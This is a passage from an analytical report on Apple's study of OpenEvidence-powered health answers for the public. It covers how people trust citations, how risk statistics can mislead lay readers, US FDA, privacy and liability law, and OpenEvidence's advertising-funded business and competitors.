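People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or become suspicious when they saw a strange link. The correlation is consistent with either explanation. Sohn et al. (2025) summarise research in which people who checked mismatched sources reported sharply lower trust, which suggests that checking has some effect. They also estimate that about a quarter of ChatGPT citations fail to support the answer.

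The questions in Ding's experiment could be about anything, and people may take more care with questions about their health. The evidence on this is mixed. In *But it sounded confident*, participants rated their trust in a chatbot's medical advice about two points lower when the advice was inaccurate, so they could detect at least some errors. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about health were no more or less trusting than the rest. But *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* reports an experiment in which 828 people read short texts on nutrition. Many overlooked the information about the source, and those who noticed it rarely changed their judgement of the text.

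Opening a source seems to help. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) cites research in which people who clicked on links relied on AI answers more appropriately and were more accurate, but few people clicked. It also cites an experiment in which disclaimers about an AI's limits did not change users' trust, so Apple's notice that the study app is not meant to diagnose or treat anything may have little effect on how participants view its answers.

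For a lay user, OpenEvidence has an advantage over ordinary chatbots because its references exist. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) describes an audit in which five chatbots made a total of 25 attempts to list ten scientific references. None produced a fully accurate list, and some of the papers were invented. A reader who tries an invented link may discover the problem, but a link from OpenEvidence will normally open a genuine paper in a respected journal, which looks convincing even if the paper is about a different kind of patient.

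Citations might be easier to check if the app opened the paper at the relevant sentence instead of the top of the abstract, and stated above that sentence who took part in the study. A 78-year-old with failing kidneys could then see that a trial excluded people with failing kidneys, even without understanding its statistics.

### A 25% lower risk

A sentence that matches its source can still mislead a reader who isn't used to medical statistics. In a hypothetical example, a participant with diabetes asks whether a drug would protect her heart, and the system finds a trial of people with diabetes aged 50 to 75. Within five years, 4% of those on a placebo had a heart attack, compared with 3% of those on the drug. The paper reports this one-percentage-point difference as a 25% lower risk.

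Both ways of describing the benefit are correct:

- relative reduction = (4% − 3%) / 4% = 25%
- absolute reduction = 4% − 3% = 1 percentage point

Dividing 1 by the absolute reduction gives the number of people who must take the drug for one of them to benefit. Here it is 1 / 0.01, or 100 people for five years.

A clinician who reads "25% lower" will want to know what it is 25% of. If this patient's own risk is 12% and the drug works equally well for her, her risk would fall to 9%, and about 33 people like her would need treatment to prevent one heart attack. If her risk is only 1%, 400 people would need treatment. The clinician would also check the uncertainty, since a trial's results might suggest that the true reduction is probably between 5% and 41%. Among people with a 4% risk, that would mean between 2 and 16 heart attacks prevented per 1,000 people. If the drug also caused serious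 bleeding in one extra patient per 100, that harm would be about as common as the benefit for this group.

A lay reader could easily conclude that the drug saves 25 people out of every 100 who take it, which overstates the benefit 25-fold. She might then accept side effects she would otherwise refuse. A reader who already takes the drug might decide she is safe and ignore chest pain, although three quarters of the heart attacks in the trial would have happened even with the drug.

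Simple words alone don't solve this. "This drug cuts your risk of a heart attack by a quarter" is short and easy to read, and the trial appears to support it. But it leaves the reader with the same wrong impression and, by adding "your", applies an average from the trial to someone who may not resemble its participants. A good version is longer:

"In a study of people aged 50 to 75 with diabetes, about 4 in 100 had a heart attack within five years if they took a dummy pill. With the drug, it was about 3 in 100. So for every 100 people who took it, about one avoided a heart attack. Your own risk may be higher or lower. Your doctor can help you understand your risk and what side effects the drug could cause."

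A reader can picture 100 people, see that most of them would have been fine without the drug, and take a sensible question to her doctor. But she doesn't see the range of uncertainty or how the researchers defined a heart attack. She can probably do without the definition. The uncertainty is harder to leave out, because the benefit might be as small as 2 in 1,000, and a careful writer would add that the true figure could be quite a bit smaller or larger. Each such addition makes the text more accurate but makes readers less likely to finish it.

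Apple's software can tell participants the absolute risks only if it has them. If OpenEvidence's answer for clinicians says only "25% lower risk", the software can't work out from that answer that the risk fell from 4% to 3%. It would have to get those figures from the paper, or OpenEvidence would have to include them whenever it reports a relative risk. A doctor may not mind the omission, since she can look the figures up, but for the participant they are the most important part of the answer.

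### Wachter's case for shared tools

In Apple's press release, Robert Wachter predicted that shared tools would help patients prepare for appointments and lead to better conversations and next steps that "happen seamlessly." This is optimistic, but there is a good argument for it.

OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, and a critical study won't stop them. For many of them, the realistic alternative to the study app is another chatbot or a web search, not a doctor. If the patient's tool and the doctor's draw on the same guidelines and trials, they need not begin a short appointment by arguing about where the patient read something. The patient and doctor also know different things. The woman with diabetes knows that she dreads side effects and often forgets her pills, while her doctor can estimate her individual risk of a heart attack. A good answer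 before the appointment helps her ask the right question, and her doctor can then apply the medical judgement she lacks.

This is also a much easier task than the one in the Oxford study, where participants had to choose a diagnosis and a course of action by themselves. A patient who misunderstands an answer can have the mistake corrected at her appointment a few days later.

Early clinical evidence is consistent with Wachter's view. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes 100 patients at an academic medical centre who chatted with AMIE, a medical AI from Google, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took their history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. Patients were satisfied, and their attitudes to AI improved. Human supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one.

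Without a comparison group, the researchers could not show that the appointments went better than they would have otherwise. None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean many dangerous conversations in a product with millions of users. The study also included only people who already had an appointment.

### Brownstein's warning

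John Brownstein told ABC News that "accurate answers aren't always useful" and that confusing or incomplete information "can create false reassurance or delay care."

The Oxford headache conversation is close to the worst case he describes. Migraine is far more common than bleeding around the brain, so GPT-4o's suggestion was a reasonable guess for most people with a bad headache. But it was terrible advice for the patient in the scenario, who needed emergency care and might have spent the night in a dark room instead. A missed haemorrhage can kill, which is far worse than wasting time and money on an unnecessary trip to hospital. No doctor would have the chance to correct the error, because a patient who followed the advice would not see one.

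Citations could make this worse. A suggestion of migraine looks more authoritative with a link to a respected journal, and the linked paper might describe migraine accurately. The patient would have no reason to doubt the suggestion unless she knew that a sudden start was a warning sign, in which case she would probably have mentioned the sudden start in her question.

The Oxford results support only part of the warning. Chatbot users tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was, but not significantly more than the control group did. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 leaned slightly towards more urgent care than the control group, though the difference could have been due to chance. Bean and colleagues also used invented patients. Someone with a real, frightening headache might seek help whatever a chatbot suggested, or might be more eager to believe that it was nothing.

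## How US law treats software for clinicians and software for patients

In 2016, Congress created an exemption from medical device regulation for software whose readers are health professionals and can check the reasoning for themselves. The exemption may cover OpenEvidence when it recommends apixaban to a doctor, but not when it gives the same recommendation, with the same links, to the doctor's patient.

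### The exemption for clinicians' software

A product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software that meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that it issued on 29 January and that was still in force late in the year. The guidance is not legally binding. To qualify, software must meet all of these conditions:

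- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals or patterns from sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as studies, guidelines or a patient's lab results.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software to make a decision about a patient.

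OpenEvidence's service for clinicians fits most of this well. It draws on journals and guidelines, and users must prove their profession to get full access. Its links help doctors review the basis for an answer, but FDA also recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the output alert the professional to missing information. An answer to the anticoagulant question should therefore flag that the doctor left out the patient's weight and creatinine level.

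Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the same document, includes the example of a program that ranks depression treatments for a clinician using a database of studies. FDA considers it a device because the clinician cannot get the full study reports and the program does not identify the studies that best match the patient. OpenEvidence's links also sometimes lead only to an abstract, and an answer could cite the ARISTOTLE trial for a patient whose kidney function would have excluded her from it. These weaknesses would not necessarily make OpenEvidence a device, but adding citations is not always enough to avoid that classification.

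FDA also excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption, reasoning that a professional who must decide quickly is unlikely to have time to review the evidence. Emergency doctors use OpenEvidence, but their use alone does not establish that its maker intended it for such decisions.

### What changes when the reader is a patient

FDA states that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". Adding links or using plainer language would not exempt them, because Congress limited the exemption to software for health professionals. The limit makes practical sense because a lay user may be unable to judge a study, and few people open the links.

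This does not mean that every consumer health app needs the agency's permission. A company has four main routes, and only the last normally requires FDA review before launch:

| Route | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Reference material and patient education | The software must not diagnose the reader or direct treatment |
| General wellness | Low-risk products for fitness, sleep, stress and similar purposes | The product must not guide medical care |
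| Enforcement discretion | Software that may be a device but that FDA considers low-risk enough to leave alone | FDA can change its policy |
| Device authorisation | Software that FDA actively regulates | The company must supply evidence of safety and effectiveness |

FDA can treat the functions of one product differently, so an app may contain both an unregulated medical dictionary and a regulated dose calculator. That works well when the developer decides what each screen does, but in a chat app, the user's next question can move the conversation between unregulated and regulated functions.

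### A lab term, a heart rate and a headache

Suppose the woman with failing kidneys sees "creatinine" on a lab report and asks what it means. The app explains that creatinine is a waste product the kidneys remove from the blood, and that a high level can mean they are working poorly. This is general information, like an entry in a medical dictionary. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* puts dictionaries and patient education outside device regulation. It also excludes software that helps patients decide what to ask their doctors, which is close to one of Apple's aims for the study app.

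She might then type, "Mine is 2.6. Should I halve my apixaban?" A direct reply would be a treatment recommendation to a patient. The nearest example in Innolitics' transcript is software that calculates an insulin dose for a person with diabetes. FDA classes that software as a device partly because its user is not a health professional. The app could instead explain how doctors choose the dose and tell her not to change it without asking her doctor, which would be closer to patient education.

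The answer about heart rate is harder to classify. The 52-year-old in the earlier example had shared data showing that her resting heart rate rose over three months. In *General Wellness* (2026), FDA allows low-risk products to display trends and relate them to sleep, activity or stress. The app could tell her that her heart rate rose while she was exercising less, and suggest regular walks. It could also say that seeing a professional may be helpful, as long as it did not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment.

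But a good answer would also have suggested that she ask her doctor about blood tests for anaemia and thyroid problems. That suggestion names two conditions and prompts a specific medical step, so it would probably take the app outside the wellness policy. A vaguer answer such as "Keep an eye on it" would stay within the policy, which gives Apple a legal reason to prefer it. Apple could try to keep the fuller answer by presenting the tests as questions for her doctor and relying on the patient-education policy, but FDA has not made clear whether that policy covers questions the app has chosen by analysing her own readings.

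Software that analyses heart data can count as a medical device even when its user is a doctor. In its examples, FDA treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. It does not raise that objection to software that uses daily readings from a wearable. Three monthly averages would probably be acceptable on this point, but a continuous record from a watch would not.

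A suggested diagnosis carries the most legal risk. In the Oxford scenario, a person has a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. Software for doctors can list possible diagnoses for these symptoms and remain exempt. Under the 2026 guidance, FDA will also tolerate a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable and the software meets the other conditions. But bleeding around the brain is an emergency, so software designed to detect it would be a device even when doctors use it.

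If the app tells the patient that she probably has a migraine, it is no longer giving general information or wellness advice. The developer's best remaining argument for avoiding review is enforcement discretion, which FDA's mobile-app policy extends to symptom checkers that use a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a provider. A chatbot that lists migraine and bleeding as possibilities and explains which symptoms need emergency care resembles those checkers, but one that concludes she probably has a migraine and recommends a dark room goes further. It is also unclear whether a policy written for checklists covers a model that can write a different answer each time.

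### How a company could get authorisation

A company that wants its app to diagnose patients normally needs authorisation. The usual route is 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The company can make a De Novo request for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval.

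FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that uses generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. The first company to seek authorisation for a medical chatbot would lack an obvious predecessor and might need the De Novo route. FDA runs a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data on real patients without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that companies don't want to go first, and that most are avoiding regulated uses until FDA clarifies its expectations.

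On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It proposes judging risk by what the software does, from supplying information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of a wrong output. The paper does not change current policy, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA did not explain which generative AI functions count as devices. The law firm expects that formal policy could take months or years. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

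MedTech Dive also reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside FDA's purview, which seems to conflict with the agency's position on software that advises patients. The difference is probably intended use. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is a general-purpose product that some people ask about their health. Apple and OpenEvidence could not easily make the same argument, because they built the study app for health questions.

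### What Apple's disclaimer achieves

Apple says in the footnote that the app is not for diagnosis or treatment and does not replace a professional's advice, which is useful evidence of what the company intends the app to do. Apple also tells participants to verify medical information with a clinician, which could help it answer a later claim that it failed to warn them.

The footnote does not settle the app's legal status. Regulators can infer a product's intended use from its advertising and design as well as its maker's formal statements. FDA's wellness guidance includes the user interface and functionality among the things that can disqualify a product. If the app regularly told people which disease they probably had, the footnote would not make those answers general information. If the app used lab results to guide treatment, the footnote would not make it a wellness product.

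Apple's research purpose does not automatically exempt the app from FDA's device rules. FDA has separate rules for studies that test a device's safety or effectiveness, and even a low-risk study generally needs informed consent and approval from an ethics board. Apple could argue that the app is not a device, or that the study examines how people use health information rather than whether a device works. The strength of both arguments depends on what the app tells people.

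### Which privacy laws follow the data

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies mostly to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle data for them. It therefore covers a creatinine result in a hospital's records. If the patient downloads the result to her phone and shares it with an app that is not run on the hospital's behalf, HIPAA generally doesn't protect the app's copy, though it still covers the hospital's.

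If OpenEvidence handles identifiable patient data for a hospital, it is normally a contractor bound by HIPAA. But in the Apple study, participants give their data to an app that does not provide their medical care or handle data on their doctors' behalf, so HIPAA probably does not apply.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, covers some of the gap with its Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule applies to many health apps that can draw identifiable information from more than one source. The study app probably qualifies, because it can combine what participants type with HealthKit data. A company that discovers a breach must notify the FTC, and must notify affected users within 60 days. Breaches include disclosures that users did not authorise, even if no hacker was involved. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a prescription discount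 service that had shared users' health information with advertising companies. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

The rule mostly covers notification, so it does not give users a general right to delete their data or stop a company from collecting it. The FTC can also act against deceptive promises. For example, if Apple broke its pledge not to train AI models on study data, the agency could sue even without a breach.

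Washington State's My Health My Data Act is stricter. A company must get a person's consent to collect health data that the service they requested doesn't require, and separate consent to share the data for other purposes. Selling the data requires a signed authorisation. People can ask the company to delete their data and can sue under the state's consumer protection law. Nevada's similar law does not allow private lawsuits. California extends its medical confidentiality law to some apps that store medical information.

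Washington's law excludes data used in certain public-interest research if an independent ethics board approves and monitors the work and finds adequate privacy safeguards. This exception could apply to Apple's study, though Apple did not name such a board in its announcement. If the study qualifies, participants in Washington may have to rely more on the consent form than on the state law to protect their data. A later consumer product could not use the exception merely because Apple had tested it in a study.

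These laws protect identifiable data. If OpenEvidence receives only anonymised questions, as press reports suggest, it may have fewer obligations than Apple, unless the text of the questions still reveals who asked them.

### Who is liable for a wrong answer

If OpenEvidence recommends the wrong dose of apixaban and a doctor prescribes it, a patient who bleeds can sue the doctor for malpractice. The court will ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have prescribed that dose, and relying on the software is a weak defence if the correct dose was on the drug's label. The patient could also sue OpenEvidence, but the company would argue that the doctor made an independent decision. Courts in most states accept a related argument from drug companies, which can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. It is uncertain whether courts would extend that principle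 to medical AI.

When the answer goes straight to the patient, there may be no doctor to sue. Apple and OpenEvidence can no longer argue that a professional should have caught the mistake. The patient still has to show that the companies were careless or the product was defective, and that she was injured because she followed the answer. The companies would probably reply that she ignored the disclaimer, left out an important symptom or would have stayed at home anyway.

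Older cases about books favour the companies. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher because product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book, and the publisher had no duty to check them. Unlike a book, which gives every reader the same text, the study app writes an answer to one person's question and may use that person's health data.

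A 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is less favourable to chatbot companies. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over defects in a chatbot app's design, rather than over the ideas it expressed. Other courts may not agree, but under that approach the patient with the headache might have a better case arguing that the app should have asked whether the pain came on suddenly than arguing that its description of migraine was wrong.

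States can also sue AI companies. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints include allegations that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. Its reply addresses children's safety more than the accuracy of medical advice. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

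These suits matter for Apple and OpenEvidence because a state can challenge how a company advertises a product's safety without bringing a malpractice case. A disclaimer would offer limited protection if the rest of the marketing gave consumers a false impression. Apple has been fairly careful so far and acknowledged the limits of such tools when it announced the study.

If a participant won a case over the study app, OpenEvidence and Apple might still dispute which of them should pay. OpenEvidence could have supplied the wrong dose, or Apple's rewording could have removed a warning. Their contract may settle this, but it is not public. If OpenEvidence has already deleted its copy of the answer, a court may find it hard to tell which company made the mistake.

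## How OpenEvidence earns money and what Apple adds

OpenEvidence earns most of its money from drug and device companies that advertise to doctors. Participants in the Apple study can't prescribe drugs, so their questions are worth much less to those advertisers. Neither company has announced another way for OpenEvidence to earn money from the study.

### Advertising to prescribers

OpenEvidence is free for clinicians. Drug and device companies pay to show them short video ads matched to their searches, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. The doctor who asked about an anticoagulant for the woman with failing kidneys might watch an ad for one just before reading the answer.

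Sacra, a private-company research firm, estimates that OpenEvidence's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $7.9 million at the end of 2024 to $150 million a year later and $300 million in July 2026. PYMNTS's *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (2026) gives the same July figure, citing an anonymous source in The Information, a technology news site, so the two reports may rely on the same insider. If that figure is right, OpenEvidence earns a little less than half as much as UpToDate, which took in about $690 million in 2025.

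OpenEvidence earns $300 million a year, or about $25 million a month. Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that verified US clinicians were asking more than 40 million questions a month in August, so each question brings in roughly 60 cents. Yam News, a Taiwanese news site, cites a JAMA Network study that counted just over 703,000 monthly users in June, which puts annual revenue at about $430 per user. Asplund writes in *OpenEvidence at $50M/year growing 30% MoM* that UpToDate charges hospitals about $500 a seat. OpenEvidence therefore earns nearly as much per doctor from advertisers as it might from subscriptions, without having to persuade doctors or hospitals to pay.

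Advertisers usually pay per thousand views. Asplund put OpenEvidence's price at $70 to $150 per thousand in 2025, compared with $5 to $15 on Facebook or Instagram. Sacra now reports prices that reach $1,000 or more per thousand, which is at least a dollar each time a doctor sees an ad.

Executives have also said that the company sells only a tenth of its available advertising space, as Battelle (2026) noted in January in *Health Takes Center Stage, Open Evidence Acquired (Predictions 2026, #5 and #4)*. If so, its revenue could grow a great deal without new users, but the claim doesn't fit well with the other figures. OpenEvidence was then selling about $12 million of ads a month, and doctors had consulted it 18 million times in December. Even if advertisers paid a dollar a view, they would be buying 12 million views a month. If that were a tenth of the available space, there would be 120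 million spaces, or nearly seven for each consultation. At $150 per thousand views, there would be 44 for each consultation. Doctors wait about five seconds for a standard answer, which is too short to show that many ads, so the company is either counting spaces elsewhere in the app or being very optimistic.

Sacra reports that OpenEvidence has a gross margin of 90%, so direct costs take about a tenth of revenue. According to PYMNTS, the company still only breaks even on cash flow, because it spends heavily on training its models.

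### Free deployment in hospitals

Hospitals have made OpenEvidence available in many more places but, so far, have apparently brought it little revenue. Sutter Health (2026), a California hospital group, announced in February that the service would run inside its patient records software. UTMB (2026), a university hospital system in Texas, switched on a similar link in March and reports that users and questions have grown strongly since then. Mount Sinai, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and NewYork-Presbyterian also signed up during the year.

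On 3 December OpenEvidence extended the offer to every US health system and practice. According to Pennic (2026) in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, it charges no licence or integration fees and counts more than 500 health systems and provider groups as partners. Hughes (2026) suggested in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that the free offer could set it apart in a highly competitive market. At UpToDate's price of about $500 a seat, a system with 9,000 doctors, such as Mount Sinai, would pay about $4.5 million.

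Sacra reports that Sutter, Mount Sinai and Cedars-Sinai all use the version with ads, so OpenEvidence currently relies on advertisers even inside hospitals. Nadler said in May that the company was also "pioneering a non-ad-supported, standard AI enterprise model", according to Fierce Healthcare. This model does not exist yet, and Sacra expects it to be a paid product for large health systems that need more customisation.

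The link to patient records makes OpenEvidence's reliance on advertising more sensitive. Six months after Cedars-Sinai introduced the service, more than 60% of questions there drew on the patient's record, according to Pennic. A record can reveal that a patient has stopped responding to one drug and may soon need another, which the second drug's maker would like to know. At Cedars-Sinai, OpenEvidence may use patient data only for decisions about that patient's care and does not store the data, according to Sacra. If all its hospital contracts have the same terms, advertisers can target the doctor's specialty or question but not the patient's history.

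### Whether advertisers could influence the answers

Battelle, a journalist who has long written about search engines, makes the conflict-of-interest objection most directly. He argues that Google and Instagram can take drug companies' money fairly comfortably because they mostly carry other people's content. He sees a more awkward situation when a product generates its own assessment of a drug's benefits while the drug's maker pays for ads. He was thinking mainly of ChatGPT and similar products for the public, and considered ads aimed at doctors relatively safe.

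The objection still applies to OpenEvidence, because its system chooses which studies a doctor sees. A small change in ranking could move a trial that favours an advertiser's drug from fifth place to first. Every sentence in the answer might still be accurate and have a working link, and an individual doctor probably wouldn't notice the change.

Drug advertising may not bias OpenEvidence's answers. Medical journals have carried drug ads for generations while their editors decided what to publish, and most doctors still trust them. OpenEvidence also has a strong commercial reason to keep its answers unbiased, since doctors who caught it favouring an advertiser could switch to a free competitor the same day. Doctors can also use its links to check an answer against the original research, which is more than a drug company's sales representative usually offers.

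A journal's readers can learn who edits it and what its advertising rules are, but it is unclear what rules OpenEvidence applies to keep advertisers from influencing its ranking and writing models, or whether anyone outside the company checks. Researchers could test for such influence by asking the same few hundred drug questions before, during and after an advertising campaign and recording which drugs the answers recommend.

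An ad can also affect a prescription without changing the answer, and advertisers pay for that influence. A doctor choosing an anticoagulant may read a balanced answer but remember the brand name from a video ad. In a survey reported by EMARKETER, 45% of doctors were open to messages from drug companies in AI summaries or alerts, though only 14% were very open.

A different conflict could arise if OpenEvidence develops its own drugs. Nadler told Forbes that the company plans to use data from Memorial Sloan Kettering and the NCCN's guidelines to develop possible treatments, according to Fierce Healthcare. Sacra says the target is rare cancers and expects OpenEvidence to keep a share of the profits. Any such drug is probably many years from approval. But if one succeeds, OpenEvidence could be answering oncologists' questions about treatments while owning one of them, and a rule about outside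 advertisers would not cover that.

### From $1 billion to $15 billion

Nadler first paid for OpenEvidence himself, then raised money from friends and family in 2023. Sacra lists five larger rounds since then:

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $75 million | $1 billion | Sequoia Capital |
| July 2025 | $210 million | $3.5 billion | GV (Google's venture arm), Kleiner Perkins |
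| October 2025 | $200 million | $6.1 billion | GV |
| January 2026 | $250 million | $12 billion | Thrive Capital, DST Global |
| September 2026 | $250 million | $15 billion | Byers Capital, Andreessen Horowitz |

In January, investors valued the company at about 80 times its annualised revenue. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) attributes their confidence to rapid adoption by doctors and to targeted drug advertising. By September the multiple had fallen to 50, because revenue had doubled while the valuation rose by only a quarter. That is still very high for a company that depends on advertising, and makes sense only if investors expect revenue to keep growing fast or to come from new sources.

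Between those two rounds, OpenEvidence considered raising $200 million at a valuation of $20 billion. PYMNTS, again citing The Information, reported in July that the round would probably not go ahead, partly because new shares would dilute the existing owners' stakes. This explanation is hard to accept because the company would have given up only about 1% of its shares, and two months later it gave up about 1.7% at a lower valuation. Perhaps investors were unwilling to pay the higher price, or the September investors offered something besides money.

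Hospitals might have invested in OpenEvidence. IT之家's *又一家AI明星公司诞生* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, attributes the September funding to several hospital systems and Andreessen Horowitz. This is compatible with Sacra's list if the hospitals invested smaller amounts. A hospital that owns shares in OpenEvidence gains when its doctors use the service more, so it should tell them about the investment, particularly if it also chooses the AI tool for their records software.

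### Competition for doctors

OpenEvidence now competes with companies whose businesses were once separate from its own. Asplund's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity* describes how OpenEvidence's note-taking and phone services took it into Doximity's core business. Doximity earned $645 million in the year to March 2026, up 13%, and has added its own AI search and note-taking.

OpenEvidence also sued Doximity in the summer of 2025, and the dispute grew into lawsuits on both sides, with accusations of corporate espionage and of impersonating doctors. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that they settled in October 2026. The settlement spares both companies the cost and risk of a trial, and a future buyer of OpenEvidence would not inherit the case. It doesn't weaken Doximity as a competitor, and both companies still want the same doctors to use their apps and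 the same drug companies to pay for access to those doctors.

OpenAI may be a greater threat. In April 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is also free for verified clinicians, and many doctors already used ordinary ChatGPT. According to Sacra, OpenEvidence is protected by its journal licences, specialised models and place in hospital software. The licences could become more expensive as publishers learn what their content is worth to AI companies.

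### What Apple and OpenEvidence have disclosed

The contract between Apple and OpenEvidence is not public. The companies have not announced whether Apple pays OpenEvidence, whether either may work with a competitor, or how long the agreement lasts. The study will run for more than 12 months, according to press reports, but the contract won't necessarily end when the study does.

Apple and OpenEvidence have not announced any advertising in the study app, and there are good reasons to expect none. Apple's App Store rules prohibit apps from using HealthKit data for advertising. Ads would also undermine the research, because if a participant rated an answer about cholesterol as untrustworthy, Apple would not know whether she doubted the answer or disliked the statin ad beside it.

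Without ads or a fee, OpenEvidence would lose money on every answer. Its gross margin implies a direct cost of about 6 cents per question. If all 200,000 participants asked ten questions a week, the resulting 104 million questions a year would cost OpenEvidence about $6 million. This estimate is rough because some costs don't rise with each question. A company with $300 million in revenue could easily treat $6 million as marketing, and Apple may well be paying it.

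Being associated with Apple may be worth more to OpenEvidence than a fee. Few people outside medicine had heard of OpenEvidence before November, and Apple is very careful about which health products it associates itself with. The study could also show whether the technology works for the public, and a good result would help OpenEvidence negotiate with Apple or anyone else.

The study adds much less to what Nadler considers the company's main advantage, its data. He told CNBC that even a rival that copied OpenEvidence's partnerships would lack its data from hundreds of millions of doctors' consultations, according to Health Tech World's *OpenEvidence doubles valuation to US$12bn after funding*. Because the study limits training and keeping data, OpenEvidence probably can't build a similar collection of lay users' questions. It may learn from Apple's published findings, but its competitors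 can learn from them too.

### Why lay users are worth less to advertisers

A doctor can prescribe the advertised drug to dozens of patients, while a patient can at most ask for it, and only if she has the disease.

Suppose a drug earns its maker $6,000 a year per patient, and one ad view in 1,000 leads a doctor to start one more patient on it. A thousand views then bring in $6,000, so the maker would gladly pay $1,000 for them. If the company shows the same ad to lay users, most won't have the disease, many who do will never mention the ad to a doctor, and the doctor may choose another drug anyway. If one view in 100,000 leads to a prescription, a thousand views bring in $60. These numbers are invented, but an ad view by a doctor does lead to more prescriptions than one by a patient, which explains much of the difference in price.

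OpenEvidence also verifies who its doctors are, so an advertiser can pay to reach only cardiologists. Drug companies can buy data on what individual doctors prescribe and use it to check whether a campaign worked. The study app has no comparable way to target ads or measure their effect.

At Facebook's $5 to $15 per thousand views, one ad with each of the study's 104 million answers would bring in $0.5 million to $1.6 million a year. The same number of questions from clinicians would bring in more than $60 million. An ad at the top of the Facebook range earns 1.5 cents, so the app would need four ads with every answer to cover the estimated 6 cents of direct costs. Health ads can sell for more than ordinary social media ads, because a person who asks about migraine has revealed an interest in migraine drugs. But using that information creates the kind of legal trouble GoodRx had with the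 FTC.

Battelle thought it would be "quite another" thing to show consumers the drug ads that doctors see. An oncologist who watches a video about a new drug knows roughly what the alternatives are, but a frightened patient may mistake the ad for part of the medical answer.

### The study's reach and its rivals

If every participant asked ten questions a week, the Apple study would produce 2 million questions a week, less than 1% of the 300 million that OpenAI reports for health questions on ChatGPT. Ten is a generous assumption, because OpenAI has also reported that 230 million people a week discuss their health with ChatGPT, according to TechCrunch, which suggests that each person asks only one or two questions. At that rate, the Apple study would produce about a tenth of 1% as many health questions as ChatGPT receives.

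Clinicians ask OpenEvidence roughly 9 million questions a week, so 2 million more would increase its volume by about a fifth. The study is large enough to test whether the system can handle the public's questions, but far too small to challenge ChatGPT.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have a head start with consumers. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It can read data from Apple Health, so an iPhone owner can already ask about her resting heart rate without joining Apple's study. OpenAI has promised to keep health data separate from its other data, though Battelle doubts that such separation holds well in an industry built on advertising.

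Anthropic followed within days with Claude for Healthcare, which serves insurers and hospitals as well as patients. The American Bazaar reports that users can connect data from phones and smartwatches. US subscribers to the paid Pro and Max plans can also share their lab results, according to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*. These come through HealthEx, a start-up that combines a user's records from different hospitals after she proves her identity and logs in to her patient portals. When she asks a question, Claude retrieves only the relevant parts of her records (Fortune, 2026). She can withdraw access at any time, and HealthEx says nobody uses her data to train models.

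Google's AI Overviews reach people who haven't chosen a health product. The company has also tested a Gemini-based health coach in its Fitbit app, mainly for exercise and sleep. In January, Battelle relayed a report that Google was working on a competitor to ChatGPT Health.

The study app's main advantage over these products is the licensed medical literature behind its answers, if the publishers' licences cover the public. It has no clear advantage in personal data. HealthKit includes lab results, but Claude can fetch a patient's records from several hospitals, and ChatGPT can read much of what is on the phone. Apple's strongest asset is the iPhone, because many owners wouldn't look for another app if Apple put health answers in one they already had.

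### A licence for Apple's Health app or Siri

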